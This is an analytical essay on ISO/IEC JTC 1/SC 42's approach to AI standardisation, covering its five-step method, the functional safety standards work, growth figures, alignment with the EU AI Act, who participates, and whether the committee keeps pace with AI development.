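Diab (2024) gave the fullest version of the idea in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, a talk prepared for the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. He said that early IT standards dealt with performance on a well-understood problem, and that cost, security and privacy became more important as computers spread. AI, in his account, adds ethical and societal demands and brings in regulators and social scientists from an early stage. He also gave more weight to certification by outside auditors.

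All of these statements include the aim of wide adoption and the plan to write general standards that others can build on. The 2024 talk added an explicit method, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 repeated almost word for word in its 2025 business plan, so the chair's account is now also the committee's official one.

The latest material is thinner. AIQURIS's *Scaling AI With Global Standards*, a company's undated summary of a podcast with Diab, presents standards as a way to move AI from experiments into everyday business. It mentions more than 70 participating countries, which suggests a date of 2025 or later. SC 42's parent organisations have adopted similar language. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that ISO, IEC and ITU committed to considering social as well as technical questions when they develop standards. That fits Diab's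 approach, but it doesn't show that he influenced the statement.

### The method, step by step

The 2025 plan sets out five steps:

1. Look at the context in which people will use the technology.
2. Find out what the technology can do, what business, regulation, policy and ethics demand of it, and how people in many different fields use it.
3. Turn these findings into technical requirements.
4. Publish horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, on subjects such as terminology, system design and management.
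5. Help sector committees, researchers and open-source projects to build on them.

For the second step, SC 42 relies heavily on a collection of use cases, which grew from more than 130 in 2021 to over 185 in the 2024 edition. Diab calls use cases the "currency" between standards committees. In a use case, a doctor can describe how a diagnostic tool fits into a clinic without knowing how to write a technical requirement. SC 42 has also adapted its use case form so that contributors can include ethical information.

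The ISO/IEC AI workshops, which SC 42 launched in May 2022, are another source of ideas. They are freely available, so people outside the committee can take part. The June 2023 programme included the use of AI to detect a brain injury from recordings of brain activity, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. For December 2023, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed talks on dentistry and stomach inflammation. The sessions on standards drew more on insiders. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed David Boyd, who leads SC 42's data group, among the speakers on data standards at a later workshop. The workshops therefore promote the committee's work as well as gathering ideas for it. In September 2025, SC 42 reported that it was unclear whether ISO, IEC or both would produce the workshops in future.

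The third step is the hardest, and the plan explains it least. The plan gives no rule for turning a demand such as fairness into a requirement, or for choosing between demands that conflict. For instance, detailed records of what an AI system does can help investigators but harm privacy. In practice, the experts in a working group have to negotiate an answer.

A standard written only for interoperability might define the format in which a hospital scanner sends an image to a diagnostic tool, and engineers could test it by connecting the two. The connection could work even if the developer had trained the tool on patients quite unlike the hospital's. Under SC 42's ecosystem approach, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 addresses that gap by requiring organisations to manage how they choose training data.

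Many parts of the approach Diab calls "novel" are older. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SC 42's risk guidance builds on ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. It is more unusual for one IT committee to try to cover the whole range, from computing methods to ethics.

### An example: AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, as when a sensor stops a robot arm because somebody has stepped too close. Diab was already using robots that work beside people as an example in 2019.

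SC 42's work on functional safety began with the context of use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three situations. AI may perform the safety function itself, conventional equipment may guard a machine that AI controls, or engineers may use AI to design safety functions. In the first situation, a wrong output from the AI could lead directly to an injury. In the second, engineers can use methods they already trust.

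To gather the demands, SC 42 worked with SC 65A, an IEC subcommittee that writes general standards for the safety of electronic control systems. Their report describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements. It came out in January 2024, seven months late.

In 2023 the two committees formed a joint working group, JWG 4, to carry out the third step. The group is writing TS 22440, a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, the work also considers how security threats can affect safety. Technical specifications are for subjects that are still developing, and the group may later turn this one into a full International Standard.

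In September 2025 the group planned to hold the ballots on the series within 12 months and publish it within 36. ISO/IEC closed comments on the examples part in April 2026, so to keep to its plan the group had about five months to hold the next ballot on that part.

The last two steps have therefore only partly happened. But SC 42's health group is already checking whether the series needs extra requirements for health care, and the European committee on AI standards has joined in developing the series. Denmark, Australia and Germany also have identical national editions of ISO/IEC's earlier report.

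The car industry is a harder test. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists the road vehicles committee's proposals for its own AI safety documents, including one on definitions and concepts. The list doesn't show whether the committee will reuse SC 42's definitions. If it does, the fifth step will be working as Diab intends. If it writes different ones, a company that makes both cars and factory robots may have to use two vocabularies.

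Other committees have no general duty to follow SC 42. Potter (2025), in *Watching the Shift*, writes from the viewpoint of ISO's records management committee that every other technical committee must now take SC 42's work into account. This shows interest from outside computing, but the "must" is Potter's judgement. In May 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1 was still setting up a group to argue for a formal way to identify committees with a "horizontal function".

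### What the growth figures measure

SC 42 has grown steadily by every count it publishes. The table combines figures from Diab's talks and interview, the 2025 plan and an archived ISO page from December 2020. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Date | National bodies | Published | In progress | Liaisons | Active joint working groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Just under 12 | – | 2 | – | – |
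| January 2019 | 33 | – | 10 | More than 20 | 1 |
| December 2020 | 47 | 6 | 22 | – | – |
| December 2022 | 52 | – | – | More than 50 | – |
| February 2024 | 64 | 25 | 35 | More than 60 | 4 |
| September 2025 | 75 | 40 | 61 | More than 85 | 6 |

The rise in liaisons and joint groups is the best support for Diab's account, because the approach depends on other committees taking part. In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added joint groups on financial systems and on conformity assessment (checking whether something meets stated requirements). It also accepted a project proposed by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

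The number of publications needs more careful interpretation because it combines very different kinds of document. SC 42 counted eight publications in its latest year: two technical reports, which are only informative, two technical specifications and four full standards. Two of the standards are parts of a single series on data quality, one gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems, and one sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

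SC 42 is also one of many organisations in the field. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) describes a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. The 40 from SC 42 would be less than 6 per cent of the total, although a widely used terminology standard could matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

None of these counts shows how many organisations use the standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports "widespread attention" to ISO/IEC 42001 from industry and governments but doesn't say how many use it. The passage also looks out of date, since in November 2025 it describes a standard published in December 2023 as less than a year old. Singapore's national programme to adopt the standard and accredit certifiers is firmer evidence of use.

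Even a good count of certificates would not show whether AI systems had become safer or fairer, because an auditor who certifies an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 checks how it manages AI, not how well each of its systems performs. Testing Diab's larger claim, that the approach speeds up adoption while making it responsible, would require comparing organisations that use the standards with similar ones that do not.

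### Does it meet regulators' needs?

In 2022 Diab said the approach "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed". The European Union's AI Act is a demanding test of that claim. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard the European Commission has accepted for this purpose) can presume it meets the matching parts of the law. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have assigned the writing of these standards to a joint committee, JTC 21, which can use SC 42's work or write its own.

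It has done both. The table shows the position in December 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes the newsletter with a JTC 21 group that reviews its contents.

| Subject | Document | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Europe |
| Risk management | A separate European standard | Europe |
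| Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | EN 18229, in two parts | Europe |
| Logging what AI systems do | ISO/IEC 24970 | ISO/IEC |
| Evaluating language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | ISO/IEC |
| Statistical tests of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | ISO/IEC |

The first row is the most informative because it concerns SC 42's best-known standard. JTC 21 decided to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and ETUC reports that 21 members voted in favour, none against and five abstained. But the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, so JTC 21 is writing EN 18286 to cover them. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore still need to do more to comply with the Act.

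Part of the reason is that the standard lets an organisation check how well it meets its own objectives for AI, as Diab explained in his 2024 talk. The AI Act instead imposes objectives on companies, such as protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

In Diab's defence, he promised help, not complete coverage, and SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. An international committee also cannot write every standard around one region's law, because its member countries have quite different rules. Europe's own standards work has been slow too. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the Commission pressing for "long-overdue" standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules for high-risk AI to the availability of standards and other support.

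The record supports a modest version of Diab's claim. SC 42 supplies useful parts, especially for logging and testing, but Europe is writing several of the central requirements itself. Relations between the two committees are also less settled than SC 42's plan suggests. The plan lists the question of how to apply ISO and IEC's cooperation agreements with CEN and CENELEC under "successfully resolved", but describes the discussions as continuing.

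### Who takes part?

The approach depends on hearing from the people AI affects, and there is good evidence that formal representation in SC 42 is broad. About a third of its member countries are developing nations. In June 2026, ISO listed 26 organisations as category A liaisons, including UNESCO, Consumers International and ETUC. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has category C status.

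But membership does not guarantee attendance. For the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. If about that many national bodies attended, only about half of the member countries took part. A standards project can also last three years. An engineer at a large company can follow it as part of a paid job, but a small charity may have nobody to spare. Even the results can be expensive to read, since one retailer charges €192 for the 73-page report on functional safety.

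SC 42 recognises some of this. In April 2025 its members discussed a Canadian paper on making it easier to take part, which led to a survey of national bodies. The business plan also lists overlapping calls and "call fatigue" among the problems of growth. About half of plenary participants now join online, which cuts travel costs but can mean working through the night. In Singapore, ANSI helped organise training for south-east Asian countries, and ISO planned a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

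Consumer groups can also take part without a seat in the committee by working through their national bodies, but this helps only where the national body makes an effort to involve them. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) describes a paper on how several national bodies do so.

Much of the public criticism concerns the European committee, JTC 21. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about the transparency of European standardisation and the range of experts in the committee. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, calls in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* for funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society. These criticisms do not apply directly to SC 42, but the costs of taking part are similar.

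JTC 21 has at least surveyed its participants about the interests they represent. SC 42's plan reports more than 800 experts but does not break them down by employer or interest. Without that breakdown, it is hard to tell whether the committee's growth has brought in new kinds of people or mostly more technology specialists from more countries.

### Can it keep up with AI?

SC 42's 2025 plan listed artificial general intelligence as a possible topic five or more years away, so 2030 at the earliest. AI has advanced very quickly since that plan, and systems now carry out long software and research tasks with little human help. Five years looks like too late an estimate of when such a standard might be useful, especially as writing one can take another three.

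Generative AI shows the delay more clearly. SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave the amendment adding generative AI a 36-month timetable, with publication due in October 2026. Members had approved the text, with comments, by December 2025, so the project seemed to be on schedule. Even so, an agreed international vocabulary for generative AI would arrive almost four years after ChatGPT.

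The number of unfinished projects is also growing. In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added 17 projects and published eight documents. Projects started that year could hardly have finished, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the number in progress had risen from 35 to 61 in about 19 months. New work still starts on long timetables. In April 2026, ISO's *New Work Items* (2026) gave 36 months to a proposed framework for describing AI systems.

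Some of this slowness comes from needing dozens of countries to agree, and it does less harm in some standards than in others. A rule that an organisation must assign responsibility for its AI systems can outlast several generations of models, but a test designed for one generation may be of little use for the next.

The roadmaps are not binding, either. In September 2025 the joint group on testing had reserved the number 42119-8 for a document on systems that keep learning after release, planned for at least five years later. By April 2026 Singapore had proposed a different standard under that number, covering generative AI benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A country with a proposal ready can therefore bring an urgent subject forward.
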